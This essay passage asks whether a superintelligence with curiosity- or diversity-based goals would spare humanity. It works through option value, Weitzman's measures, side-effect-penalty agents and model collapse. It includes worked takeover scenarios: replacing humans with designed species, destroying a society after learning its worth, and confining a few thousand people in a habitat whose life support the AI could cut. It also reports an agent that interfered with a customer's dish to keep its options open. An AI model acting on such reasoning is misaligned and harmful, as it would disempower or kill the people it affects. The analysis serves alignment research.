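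The trick works only on an agent with limited computing power. An agent with unlimited power could try every possible seed and find the short description before the device revealed it. But any agent that could exist has limited power, and Schmidhuber defines interestingness for such observers, so this limit doesn't answer the objection. The objection seems right about an agent that pursues his formula literally and is clever enough to find the best way to do so. It applies less clearly to a system that developers train with the formula. Such a system might develop a broader interest in patterns and never think of building the device, much as some of the agents in the maze eventually left the television alone.

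### What it costs to escape the device

The most direct fix is to subtract the size of any new data from the agent's score when the data arrive. Each device then lowers the score by a million bits, and the agent recovers all but 256 of them by using the seed, which leaves a small net loss. But every other new observation lowers the score too. The agent would do best to sit in the dark, where its history hardly grows, so the fix removes its curiosity.

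Rewarding information gain instead limits how much the agent can get from such a device. A device with a 256-bit seed can teach the agent at most 256 bits about which seed it holds, however long the output, so the reward is about 4,000 times smaller than under compression progress. But the agent could make the seeds longer, or seal random numbers in boxes and open them one by one. Whether this brings more reward depends on its hypotheses. If they cover only the general rules by which the world works, the contents of a box are noise and bring no reward. If they also cover particular facts, every opened box adds to the agent's knowledge. Developers could stop the boxes from bringing reward by restricting the agent to general rules, but it would then also lose interest in most of human history, which consists largely of particular facts.

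A more recent measure deals with the device better. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find in data. They look for the program P that runs within the time limit and makes this total as small as possible:

**length of P + average number of bits needed to describe the data using P**

The first part is structure, which they call epiplexity. The second is what looks random to this observer. They prove that the output of a good pseudo-random generator has almost the maximum randomness and almost no epiplexity. Once the device reveals its seed, the epiplexity is still small, because a short program reproduces the output. An agent that wanted epiplexity would gain almost nothing from the device before or after the seed is revealed.

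But an agent seeking epiplexity might fill its computers with simulations of simple rules rather than spare living beings. Finzi and colleagues argue that computation can create structure for an observer to learn. Someone who watches the Game of Life and can't calculate every step will do better to learn which kinds of moving object appear and how they behave, which takes a much longer description than the rules of the game. The AI AlphaZero became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, without any human data.

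Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity as a way to choose training data, not as a goal for an agent. They use it to explain why models trained on text apply what they learn more broadly than models trained on images. This is some evidence that human writing is unusually rich in structure, but they compare only existing kinds of data, not data an agent could make for itself. They also note that structure is typically only a tiny part of the information in a dataset and the rest is random, which fits Heylighen's point that an agent can learn only a limited amount from noisy data.

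### Learning what is interesting

Another approach, used by a framework called OMNI, is to let a language model judge what is interesting, on the grounds that a model trained on human writing has absorbed human ideas of what is new and worthwhile. Such a model would probably reject the seed device as pointless, as people do. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice, but they doubt that it will guide an AI well in fields that human intuition has not reached, since what teaches a human something new may teach the AI nothing.

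Under this approach, the agent's curiosity would protect people only as far as human taste does, and humans find wars and disasters interesting too. A very capable agent might also learn to produce things that the judge rates highly but no human would want.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber want an AI to predict what it will learn from something before studying it. Earlier systems often relied on how much progress the AI had made recently. In their mathematical analysis, expected learning depends on how long ago the last breakthrough came and hardly at all on the size of recent progress. As an agent tries more and more complex explanations of the same data without success, the chance that a better one remains halves with each extra bit of complexity, ignoring a correction term. After ten bits without success, the chance is about one in a thousand.

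The proof refers to running times that no physical computer could reach, so Schmidhuber and Herrmann also ran more than two billion short programs in three simple programming systems, where recent progress again predicted further progress. An agent that followed this rule would drop a subject soon after the discoveries stopped, which fits Schmidhuber's forecast that AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it. He and Herrmann suspect that a long record of discoveries would count for more in fields such as biology, where they don't expect steady progress to end abruptly, but they haven't yet worked out when this holds. Their rule doesn't exclude the seed device either, since a row of such devices would deliver new breakthroughs on schedule.

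### Species counts and Hill numbers

Every measure of knowledge allows for substitutes, so an agent that wants variety for its own sake might seem safer to live alongside than one that wants knowledge. Ecologists measure the variety of a living community in several ways, the simplest of which is to count its species.

If variety is measured by the number of species, the best world has as many species as possible, each with only enough members to survive. Large animals score poorly because the food and space that support a herd of elephants could support many kinds of microbe. Humanity counts as one species however many languages and cities it has, and it would still count as one if the agent kept only one village.

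A plain count also treats a species with a billion members like a species with ten. Hill numbers, which the ecologist Mark Hill proposed in 1973, take abundance into account:

**D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))**

Here pᵢ is the share of all individuals that belong to species i, and q sets how much weight common species get. At q = 0 the formula gives the number of species. At q = 2 it becomes 1 ÷ Σ pᵢ². As q approaches 1, it approaches a number that depends only on the entropy of the shares, so ecologists also measure variety with the entropy formula that leads an agent to fixate on noise.

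A community of 100 animals might have 97 of one species and one of each of three others. The plain species count is 4, but the Hill number at q = 2 is only 1.06, because nearly all the animals belong to one species. An agent could raise this score by breeding the three rare species. It could also raise it to 4 by killing 96 of the 97 common animals, which would leave one animal of each species. A Hill number with q above zero can therefore give an agent a reason to kill members of any very common species, which could include humans, since they are numerous for a large animal.

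### Distances between kinds

Neither measure considers how different the species are, so a hundred nearly identical beetles count for more than an octopus, an oak and a human. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure in 1992 that starts from the distance between each pair of species, and he later used it in a rule for choosing which species to save. The distance could be a difference in genes, bodies or behaviour. A single species scores zero, and the score of a larger set follows from the scores of smaller ones:

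**V(S) = the largest value, over all species i in S, of V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)**

The last term is the distance from species i to its nearest neighbour among the others. A species therefore adds little if it closely resembles one already in the set.

Suppose a small world contains 100 humans, 100 chimpanzees and 100 octopuses. On an invented scale of difference between species, humans and chimpanzees differ by 2, and each differs from octopuses by 10. The agent removes the humans and uses their food and space to support two species of its own design, with 50 members each. Each new species differs by 10 from the other and from both chimpanzees and octopuses.

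| Measure | With humans | With two designed species instead |
|---|---|---|
| Species count | 3 | 4 |
| Hill number, q = 2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Weitzman's measure | 12 | 30 |

Every score rises, although the number of individuals stays the same. The agent loses only 2 on Weitzman's measure when the humans are removed, because the chimpanzees remain. Even one designed species would more than make up for that loss if it differed from its nearest neighbour by more than 2.

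If the agent had room for all five species, keeping the humans would raise the Weitzman score to 32. The agent therefore has a reason to replace them only because resources are scarce, which the earlier inequality represents as the opportunity cost R. Humans add 2 to the score in the larger world, so the agent would keep them unless it could add more than 2 by using their share of the food and space in some other way.

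How the agent measures the distance between kinds matters a great deal. If it compared languages, tools and institutions, humans would be far from every other animal, and losing them would reduce variety much more. But it might also be able to design beings with stranger languages and institutions than any people have. The best world by Weitzman's measure contains kinds that differ as much as possible, and one specimen of each is enough. All known life descends from common ancestors and shares much of its chemistry, so a capable designer could probably make things that differ more from one another than existing species do. An agent that couldn't do this would have a stronger reason to keep what evolution has produced.

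### Measures that count history

An agent would have less reason to replace existing species if its measure of variety gave weight to how they came about. One such measure, phylogenetic diversity, adds up the lengths of the branches on the evolutionary tree, often in years. A newly designed species adds almost nothing because its branch starts today. If humans disappeared from the small world above, the total would fall by the six or seven million years since their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and no newly designed species could offset that loss.

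This measure gives an agent a strong reason not to replace existing life, but it ranks humans low. The tuatara, a reptile from New Zealand, split from its closest living relatives roughly 250 million years ago, so an agent that could save only humans or the tuatara would save the tuatara. The score also stays the same as long as a single breeding group of a species survives.

The physicist Charles Bennett's logical depth measures the history contained in an object. Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain that an object is deep if an observer keeps finding shorter descriptions of it even after a very long computation. Random noise is shallow because nobody will ever find a shorter description of it. The output of the seed device is also shallow, because a short program produces it quickly once the seed is known. A living cell is plausibly deep, since billions of years of evolution produced it. An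 agent cannot fake depth quickly, but it could run a long, pointless calculation and keep the result. It could also store the cell's genome on a disk, and if the depth is in the genome, the copy is as deep as the original.

The agent could instead count only what arose without its own design or interference. Replacing a forest with a designed one would then always lower its score, and so would managing the forest too closely, because what grew there would be partly the agent's work. Of the measures considered here, this one gives the clearest reason to leave others undisturbed. But it requires separating natural things from designed ones, which is hard to do for wheat, dogs and cities. It might also give the agent a reason to let people die of natural diseases it could cure.

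Rationality alone doesn't require an agent to adopt such a measure. On Bostrom's account of why agents keep their goals, an agent that already wants as many different kinds as possible has a reason to refuse the switch. But an agent could have the preference from the start. Many people would rather have an old forest than a perfect replica planted last year, and an AI might learn this preference from human writing or be given it by its developers.

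An agent that wants only knowledge could have a more limited reason to value natural origin, since it would learn little from a species of its own design about the aliens that Tyler expects it to prepare for. But that reason applies to fossils and stored genomes as much as to living species.

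## Keeping options open when destruction cannot be undone

To use these measures of knowledge and variety, the agent must be able to tell what a species adds. But when it first meets humanity, it may not know whether people will ever teach it anything useful. If it destroys them and later finds that it needed them, it can't correct the mistake. In the 1970s, economists used the example of wild land to work out how much the risk of such a mistake counts in favour of waiting.

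### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered what an owner should do with land when development is permanent and its future costs and benefits are uncertain. Claude Henry analysed the same problem that year. In both analyses, preservation has extra value if the owner will know more before the next decision. Economists call this extra value "option value", or "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on a dislike of risk.

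Suppose an agent can destroy a society now and use its material, gaining 1 in each of two periods. If it spares the society, it gains nothing in the first period. In the second, the society turns out to be worth 15 with probability 0.1, and nothing otherwise. After sparing the society, the agent can still destroy it at the start of the second period and gain 1.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Expected total |
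|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy at once | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Spare, and learn nothing | 0 | 0.1 × 15 | 1.5 |
| Spare, learn the society's worth, then decide | 0 | 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 1 | 2.4 |

An agent that expects to learn nothing destroys the society, because destroying it yields 2 and sparing it yields 1.5. If the agent will learn the society's worth before the second period, it does better to spare the society in the first.

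Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes option value in a form that amounts to this:

**option value = E[max(spare, destroy)] − max(E[spare], E[destroy])**

E is the expected value, and both payoffs are from the second period. The first term is what the agent can expect if it sees the payoffs before choosing, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses knowing only their averages. Here the difference is 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9. The difference can never be negative, and it doesn't depend on the agent being cautious about risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had replaced the uncertain benefits with their averages.

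Learning adds 0.9 to the value of sparing, but the agent's net gain from sparing is only 0.4, because it gives up a certain 2 to get an expected 2.4. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes these two quantities. With the payoffs above, the prospect of learning changes the decision only if the chance that the society is valuable is between about 7% and 13%. Above that range, the agent would spare the society even if it expected to learn nothing, and below it, the agent would destroy the society at once.

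The OECD lists three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The third limits how long option value protects the society. In nine cases out of ten, the agent in the example learns that the society is worth nothing to it and then destroys it, so option value has only delayed its destruction by one period. In the tenth case, the agent learns that the society is worth 15 and spares it for that reason, so option value is no longer needed to protect it.

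An agent that learns quickly, as a superintelligence probably does, has more reason to wait, but it doesn't wait long. If it could learn the society's worth in a hundredth of the first period, it would lose only 0.01 by waiting. It would then wait even if the society had only a one in a thousand chance of being valuable, but in the other 999 cases it would destroy the society soon afterwards.

Some questions may take a very long time to settle, however clever the agent is. Tyler's suggestion about aliens provides the best candidate. An agent may not learn which facts about human history matter until it meets another civilisation, perhaps in a billion years. Option value could last that long, but to keep the option the agent would have to give up using the Earth for a billion years.

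### Letters to a future superintelligence

In 2023 James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller published an open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity. They assume it neither loves nor hates people. They first argue from option value that an agent planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, and may then discover reasons to want humans around. The letter also argues that if the agent destroys humanity, it might be punished or shunned by aliens, other AIs, or whoever is running a simulation it lives in.

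Two later passages of the letter also rely on option value, but the uncertainty is about the agent's own values. According to the first, training may have altered the agent's goals in ways it can't see, so it should not exterminate anyone until it is extremely confident that it understands itself. According to the second, the agent may one day discover a universal morality that values living things. The first passage gives the agent a better reason to wait, because a mistake about its present goals would matter by its own standards. A future moral discovery would matter only to an agent that already wants to do whatever morality turns out to require.

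Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter and extended the option-value argument from humanity to the whole biosphere. This helps a little, because people would need a working ecosystem if the agent later wanted a large human population again.

In both versions, the agent might be able to bring people back, but this could mean giving up more than keeping them alive would. In the two-period example, that comparison is too favourable to humanity, because the agent gives something up every time it spares people but would restore them in only one case out of ten. Suppose it destroys them at once, learns their worth from records, and restores them only if they prove valuable. It gains 1 in the first period. In the second, it gains 1 in nine cases out of ten, and 15 minus whatever it gives up for restoration in the tenth. This plan beats sparing them unless restoration means giving up more than 10,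 although sparing them means giving up only 1.

The letter asks an agent determined to kill everyone to at least make sure first that it could undo this. The letter's case is stronger for an agent that cannot restore a society, or that needs living people to learn what they are worth.

A commenter answered in the role of a squiggle maximiser, a relative of the paperclip maximiser. The commenter's AI says it would probably keep humans in some form while it was unsure whether they were useful, since this takes few resources. But working out the best strategy is its top priority, and it will eventually be powerful enough to do so. It says people should not expect its uncertainty to protect them for long unless they have a more concrete reason to think they will stay useful. This is the same argument as the two-period example, and the letter does not answer it. Another worry in the same discussion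 was that arguments like the letter's might persuade an AI to keep people alive without giving it any reason to make their lives worth living.

A published counter-letter, addressed to the same future reader, accepts that an AI might have reasons to keep some humans but denies that it needs billions of them, just as conserving three-toed sloths doesn't require a billion sloths. It notes that Miller and his co-authors give no calculation to show that recreating humanity would take more resources than supporting nearly eight billion people in the meantime. The counter-letter recommends keeping a few thousand people in a space habitat, where the AI could switch off life support if they caused trouble.

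Much of the counter-letter is a tirade against human nature, but this argument is sound within limits. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, had already found that some standard results need changing when an owner can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it. Suppose a reserve using 1% of the material is enough to reveal what the society is worth and, if it proves valuable, to supply the 15. The agent can then use the other 99% from the start, and its expected total rises from 2.4 to about 3.5.

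The reserve may not keep the whole option open, because an agent that doesn't know what it will want from people doesn't know which of them to keep. A few thousand people could not keep all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages alive or run a semiconductor industry. If what turns out to matter is how large societies work, the agent would have kept the wrong thing. This gives it a reason to keep more than a minimal sample, though it is hard to see how this could be a reason to let eight billion people live as they please.

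### Choosing what to save

An agent with many species to consider and limited resources also needs to decide which options to keep. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined Noah with too little room for every animal, and looked for a simple rule for ranking them. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains the result, which is a close approximation to the best possible choice:

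**priority = (distinctiveness + direct usefulness) × gain in chance of survival ÷ cost**

Distinctiveness is measured by Weitzman's distances between species, and direct usefulness covers everything else that makes a species worth having, such as a panda's charm or a goat's milk. The gain in the chance of survival matters because protection is wasted on a species that would survive without it.

The next table applies the rule to an agent that could take the whole Earth, with invented numbers.

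| What the agent keeps | Distinctiveness | Usefulness | Gain in chance of survival | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of humanity, undisturbed | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.18 |
| A few thousand people on a reserve | 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 112 |
| One more species of beetle | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 50 |

In this example, a free humanity is the most useful of the three options but ranks last because it requires far more resources. The reserve preserves all of humanity's distinctiveness as a species with a thousandth of the resources. Other numbers would give other rankings, but any rule that divides value by the resources required favours smaller forms of preservation that need fewer resources, unless the larger form is worth proportionally more.

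The rule only sets the order in which to save others. How many resources to devote to saving them is a separate decision, and an agent that found a better use for those resources might save none.

### What one more species is worth to drug discovery

Economists have tried to measure what unexplored species are worth to companies that search plants, animals and microbes for compounds that could become medicines. A company that cares only about profit resembles the agent in question because it values species only for what it can learn from them. If this search made wild land valuable enough, owners would have a selfish reason not to clear it.

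In 1996 Simpson, Sedjo and Reid estimated that the chance of finding new drugs added less than $21 to the value of a hectare, even in places with exceptionally many species. That was far too little to make conserving the land more profitable than clearing it. Rausser and Small later estimated $9,177 a hectare, more than 400 times as much.

The low estimate comes from redundancy. Suppose a new drug is worth $100 million, tests cost nothing, and a company already has 1,000 species to test. One more species adds value only if it contains the drug and none of the others do. If each species has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the drug, an extra species is worth about $100, because it almost certainly doesn't contain it. If the chance is one in a hundred, an extra species is worth about $43, because one of the others almost certainly contains the drug. The value of an extra species peaks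 at about $37,000, when the chance is about one in a thousand, which is still less than 0.04% of what the drug is worth.

The follow-up paper *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation* points out that if a species is worth little, a hectare of habitat is worth much less, since standard ecological models predict that clearing one hectare rarely eliminates a species.

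Rausser and Small object that this treats researchers as if they tested species blindly, when in fact they use biology to decide where to look first. In *Valuing Bioprospecting Leads* they argue that unusually promising species are valuable because they make the search cheaper, and that under plausible conditions some sites could be worth enough to cover the cost of conserving them.

As a second example, suppose each test costs $1,000, there is no shortage of ordinary species, and one in a thousand of them contains the drug. A company then needs about 1,000 tests on average, at a total cost of $1 million. If it knows of a species with a one-in-ten chance and tests that first, its expected cost falls to $901,000. The promising species is therefore worth $99,000 to the company, whereas one more ordinary species would be worth nothing.

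The drug's value does not affect this sum, as long as the search is worth making at all. This fits the finding in *Valuing Bioprospecting Leads* that when species are plentiful, a more profitable discovery hardly raises the value of a promising lead. Better technology lowers the lead's value. If tests became a hundred times cheaper, the species would save the company only $990. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at testing, so with the same prior information it would have less reason than a drug company to keep any particular lead.

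In *Search, bioprospecting and biodiversity conservation*, Costello and Ward examined why the two estimates differ and then made their own. They concluded that the search for drugs is unlikely to lead to much conservation by private owners.

An agent on Earth has more reason to preserve humanity than an obscure plant, because it knows of no other technological civilisation it could study instead. This reason is weaker for each individual person. An agent with a million people to study would learn very little more by keeping another million, unless it was studying something that only happens in larger populations.

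### Agents built to keep options open

Computer scientists have built small artificial agents that protect options on purpose. They were trying to solve a practical problem: a robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase in its path, since nobody mentioned the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that a broken vase matters because someone may later want the robot to put flowers in it. They therefore give the agent an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks after the current one:

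**extra reward = β × average over possible future tasks of γⁿ**

Each future task is to bring about one particular state of the world, and the agent treats all these tasks as equally likely. Here n is the number of steps a task would take, and γ is slightly below 1, so longer tasks count for less and impossible ones count for nothing. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one.

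An older method rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting point. This fails when the task itself is irreversible. A robot that makes an omelette must break eggs, and after that it has no further reward to lose by setting fire to the kitchen. Krakovna and colleagues compared the methods in simple grid worlds. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way and could not return to the starting position afterwards. The agent that valued reversibility pushed the box into a corner, where it got stuck, while the agent that valued future tasks took a slightly longer path and kept the box movable.

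The extra reward also gave the agent a reason to interfere with people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. After that, the agent can no longer do any task that involves the dish, so it took the dish off the belt, although its own task had nothing to do with sushi.

The paper works out when this happens in a world with only two states. The world changes permanently from the first state to the second unless the agent prevents it. The agent prevents the change whenever

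**probability of a task needing the first state > (1 − γ) × probability of a task needing the second**

With γ at 0.99, the agent blocks the change unless a future task is at least 100 times as likely to need the second state as the first. It does this because it can still reach the second state later from the first, but can never go back. Arrow and Fisher found the same reason for preserving land.

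An agent that spared humanity to keep its own options open would also have a reason to stop people from destroying anything else it might want later. It might prevent a nuclear war, but it might also stop people from felling forests, altering their own genes or building another AI. People would be safe from destruction but would lose control of their future.

Krakovna and colleagues correct the problem by comparing the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The agent gets full credit for a future task if it can do the task at least as quickly as it could have after doing nothing, and no extra credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. The customer would have eaten the sushi, so the agent gets no credit for saving the dish. In the version that a neural network learned, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per run. The researchers proved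 that the correction works in worlds without chance events, but they left open how to define "doing nothing" in general.

Designers can impose such a correction, but an agent that wants options for its own purposes has no reason to adopt it. A dish it saves is useful to that agent even if someone else would otherwise have eaten it.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a related method, attainable utility preservation. The agent has its main goal and a set of side goals. For each action it pays a penalty:

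**penalty = sum over side goals of |what it could achieve after acting − what it could achieve after doing nothing|**

In one of their worlds, a human walks back and forth between the agent and its goal, and contact removes the human. An ordinary agent hit the human. The agent with the penalty avoided the human because removing them would have changed how well it could achieve its side goals, although its main goal didn't involve people and the researchers had generated the side goals at random. In a test with a crate in the way, five random side goals were enough to make the agent careful, probably because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

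This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that an agent indifferent to others may spare them to keep its options open. The support is limited because the worlds are tiny and the caution comes from a penalty the researchers added. The agent went back to causing damage when the penalty's weight was too small, and never finished its task when the weight was too large.

The vertical bars in the formula also matter, because they penalise the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. An agent that seized the Earth would greatly increase what it could achieve, so this penalty would count against the seizure. Without the bars, the gain would carry no penalty, and Gallow's randomly chosen agent, with its bias towards having more choices later, would count it in favour of the seizure. Someone who relies on an agent's natural interest in keeping its options has to show that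 the agent would lose more options than it gained by taking everything. This seems doubtful for an agent that could use the whole planet.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner and other colleagues applied the method to a harder setting, SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life in which a careless move can set off chaos. An agent given a single side goal preserved green cells that an agent pursuing only its main reward could destroy.

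Robots that plan for several jobs in a row can take the same care without an added penalty. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to clear a block out of its way. A robot that considers only the current job puts the block in the blue area, then has to move it again when the next job needs that area. A robot that estimates how much work likely later jobs will take puts it in the white area instead. Because it does this to save itself work, it protects only what its own later jobs are likely to need.

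### Whose options count

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that future-task rewards and attainable utility preservation both protect the agent's own options. It reverses these priorities by allowing the agent to pursue its own objective only within a limit on harm to the person in its care.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an AI whose goal is to preserve and increase what humans are able to do. They measure a person's power roughly by how many different goals that person could achieve, without guessing which ones they have. Someone who can choose freely among eight outcomes has three bits of power, because 2³ = 8. Unreliable options count for much less. Under the paper's preferred setting, four goals that each have a 50% chance of success together count for no more than one certain goal.

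The formula gives extra weight to people with little power, so the AI can't make up for disempowering some people by helping others who already have plenty of power. Counting only one person's options can be dangerous, since an AI that helps one person may disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines this problem.

Heitzig and Potham argue that their AI would avoid irreversible changes, protect people from harm and accept correction. They support this with proofs and simplified examples, and leave experiments to a companion paper. Such an AI would have a reason to protect people's options even after it had learned everything it could from them. That reason comes from a goal its designers chose, and an agent that valued only its own knowledge would not have it.

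## Whether learning from others requires keeping them alive and undisturbed

An agent whose only reason to spare people is to learn from them could study a substitute instead, such as an archive or a simulation. If it keeps people alive, it could experiment on them rather than just watch. It would leave a free society undisturbed only if it learned more from living people than from any substitute, and more by watching them than by experimenting on them.

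### Records and samples

Even with a record that included a scan of every brain, an agent could answer only the questions that the recorded data covered. Museums keep skins of the passenger pigeon, a North American bird that died out in 1914 after decades of hunting. Geneticists have read DNA from those skins, but nobody can use them to find out how a flock of a million birds chose where to nest.

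A frozen sample is more useful than a record, since the agent can examine it again with better instruments or grow a living creature from it. But the sample doesn't preserve what such creatures learn from each other. A child grown from a frozen embryo in a world without people would have a human brain but no language, and the agent would have to teach the child one from the archive.

How much these gaps matter depends on what the agent is trying to find out. Tyler argued that superintelligences would study humans as a clue to aliens, and one critic replied that a single generation of living people should supply more than enough data. There is statistical support for this reply. When an agent is estimating a single unknown quantity, such as the share of people who would betray a friend for money, each doubling of the number of people observed adds only about half a bit of information. An agent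 that had already observed a million people would gain only six or seven more bits by observing all eight billion. It could instead study one of the many other quantities humanity offers, but it would presumably study the most useful ones first.

Tyler's question also has its own difficulty, because humanity counts as one civilisation however long it lasts. An agent that watched the Earth for another million years would know human beings extremely well, but it would still have seen only one planet where intelligent life arose.

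His critics suggested better sources of evidence than humans. If machines tend to replace the species that build them, the aliens a superintelligence meets may well be machines. Other AIs would then be a better guide to them than humans are, and AIs can differ from one another much more than people do. The agent could also create new life forms to test a hypothesis, whereas human history offers only one sequence of events. One critic granted that humans might be an inexhaustible subject, but pointed out that keeping them would still have to be a better use of resources than anything else the agent could think of.

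Tyler answered that history is irreplaceable once lost, and that early wars might destroy it before anyone had backed it up properly. But if a backup would be enough, his answer gives the agent a reason to archive history carefully but no reason to keep anyone alive.

### Simulations and processes without a shortcut

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* holds that a simulation only unfolds what its builder already knows. This is true of a simulation built from the agent's own theory of human beings. If the theory leaves out jealousy, the simulated people won't be jealous, and the agent won't notice the mistake until it compares them with real people or with records of them. But if the agent scans brains and copies them cell by cell, the copies will include structures it doesn't yet understand, and running them can teach it things it didn't know.

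The physicist Stephen Wolfram has drawn attention to processes whose outcomes seem impossible to predict by a shortcut. Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse a century ahead without following the moon hour by hour. But in a system Wolfram calls Rule 30, a row of black and white cells changes step by step according to a very short rule, and nobody has found a way to work out the colour of the middle cell after a million steps without in effect going through them all. Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible and thinks they are common in nature.

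If human history is computationally irreducible, an agent can't predict the year 3000 without working through every step that leads to it. But a full simulation could go through those steps without biological humans, just as a computer can run the cellular automaton Rule 30 correctly whatever its cells are made of. The simulation might also run much faster than the original history.

Living people are harder to replace with a simulation if the agent wants to know what those particular people will do. Small errors in the scans would grow, as they do in a weather forecast, and after some years the simulated world would have different leaders, wars and songs. This would hardly matter to an agent preparing to meet aliens, which would probably learn more from a thousand different histories of human-like creatures than from the one that really happened, provided that the simulation was accurate.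 But an agent that wanted to know who will be mayor of Lagos in 2100 would need the real Lagos. Such facts have little obvious use, though the agent might value them for their own sake.

Unpredictable complexity isn't scarce, since even a rule as short as Rule 30 keeps producing it. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, extends this to minds, arguing that on almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human, and that an AI could build others. That is plausible for an agent that likes strange minds in general. But if an agent wanted to know what evolution produces when nobody is steering it, minds it built would be a poor substitute for human ones.

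### What happens to models that learn from their own output

An agent that destroyed the beings it learned from and relied on simulations of them would be learning from its own output. Language models can end up in a similar position when they train on internet text, because earlier models wrote a growing share of it.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for each passage, and trained a second model on the continuations alone. They repeated this for several generations. Later models were worse at predicting the real articles, and wrote more of what the original model considered likely, but also some text that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a model five generations later wrote about something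 "translated into more than 100" languages.

When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. A phrase that makes up a thousandth of the real data has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. A model trained only on that sample won't learn the phrase, and neither will later models trained on its output. In an idealised case that Shumailov and colleagues analyse, each generation copies the frequencies in a finite sample from the one before, until only one item is left. A simulated humanity that drifted in this way would lose its heretics, inventors and minor languages early, and these might be what the agent wanted to study.

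Later work has made the conditions for collapse much clearer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. They point out that many of the alarming results assume researchers discard all earlier data after each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) had already found that models don't collapse if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data. In the simplest mathematical model, the number of generations before total collapse grows with the amount of data multiplied by its entropy. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with the text available today, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. They still expect some rare data to be lost.

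Even a small amount of original data helps a lot. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random tenth of the original articles into each round of training, the models got only slightly worse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data replace real data entirely, and argues that keeping even 1% of the real data changes the outcome.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether accumulating data prevents collapse or only delays it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model that trains on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one that trains on real data alone. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse, which some researchers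 apply to any loss of quality and others only to errors that grow without limit.

The most relevant result for an agent deciding whether to keep its source alive comes from Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*. They study networks of models that learn from one another. Members of the network that never change count as stable sources. These include natural data and any model that learned from natural data once and then stopped learning. A model avoids collapse if every model it learns from, directly or through others, gets information from a stable source. If even one of those models has been learning only from itself, the model collapses, even if it also has good data. Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, and their experiments support it.

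An archive remains a stable source of real data after everyone who contributed to it has died. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list keeping enough real data in the training set among the main remedies for model collapse. Other work suggests that an agent could reduce the problem without any people. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) recommends using a diverse set of models, which for a simulator would mean running many different models of humanity. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* shows that, in simple networks, generations of learners can settle on a structured set of data instead of degrading.

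*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) describes a role that living people could fill. If an outside judge, either a human or a better model, filters the synthetic data, retraining on it no longer causes collapse and can even improve the model at first. In the long run, however, the model ends up with the judge's knowledge. A superintelligence might therefore use human judges to keep its picture of human opinion accurate, but it would not want them as judges of physics. In many fields, answers can be tested against the world without human judges. AlphaZero could improve by playing against itself because the rules of the game determined who had won.

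These studies mostly assume that what the models are trying to learn stays the same. A living society changes, so an archive of it goes out of date, and an agent that wanted to follow the changes would have to keep observing. An agent that destroyed humanity would lose whatever people would have come up with later, but its archive would stop going out of date, and its knowledge of what people had been like could remain as accurate as before.

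### Watching and experimenting

The complexity-preservation essay holds that an agent that keeps people alive wouldn't interfere with them, because interference contaminates the data. But scientists routinely interfere with the things they study, because watching alone often can't show what causes what.

In an invented example, an observer from another planet sorts 100 human towns by whether they are rich and whether their people trust one another.

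| | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 40 | 10 |
| Distrustful | 10 | 40 |

Trust might make towns rich, raising the chance of wealth from 20% to 80%, or wealth might make people trusting, raising the chance of trust by the same amount. Both hypotheses predict exactly this table, so the observer could count ten thousand more towns without learning which is true.

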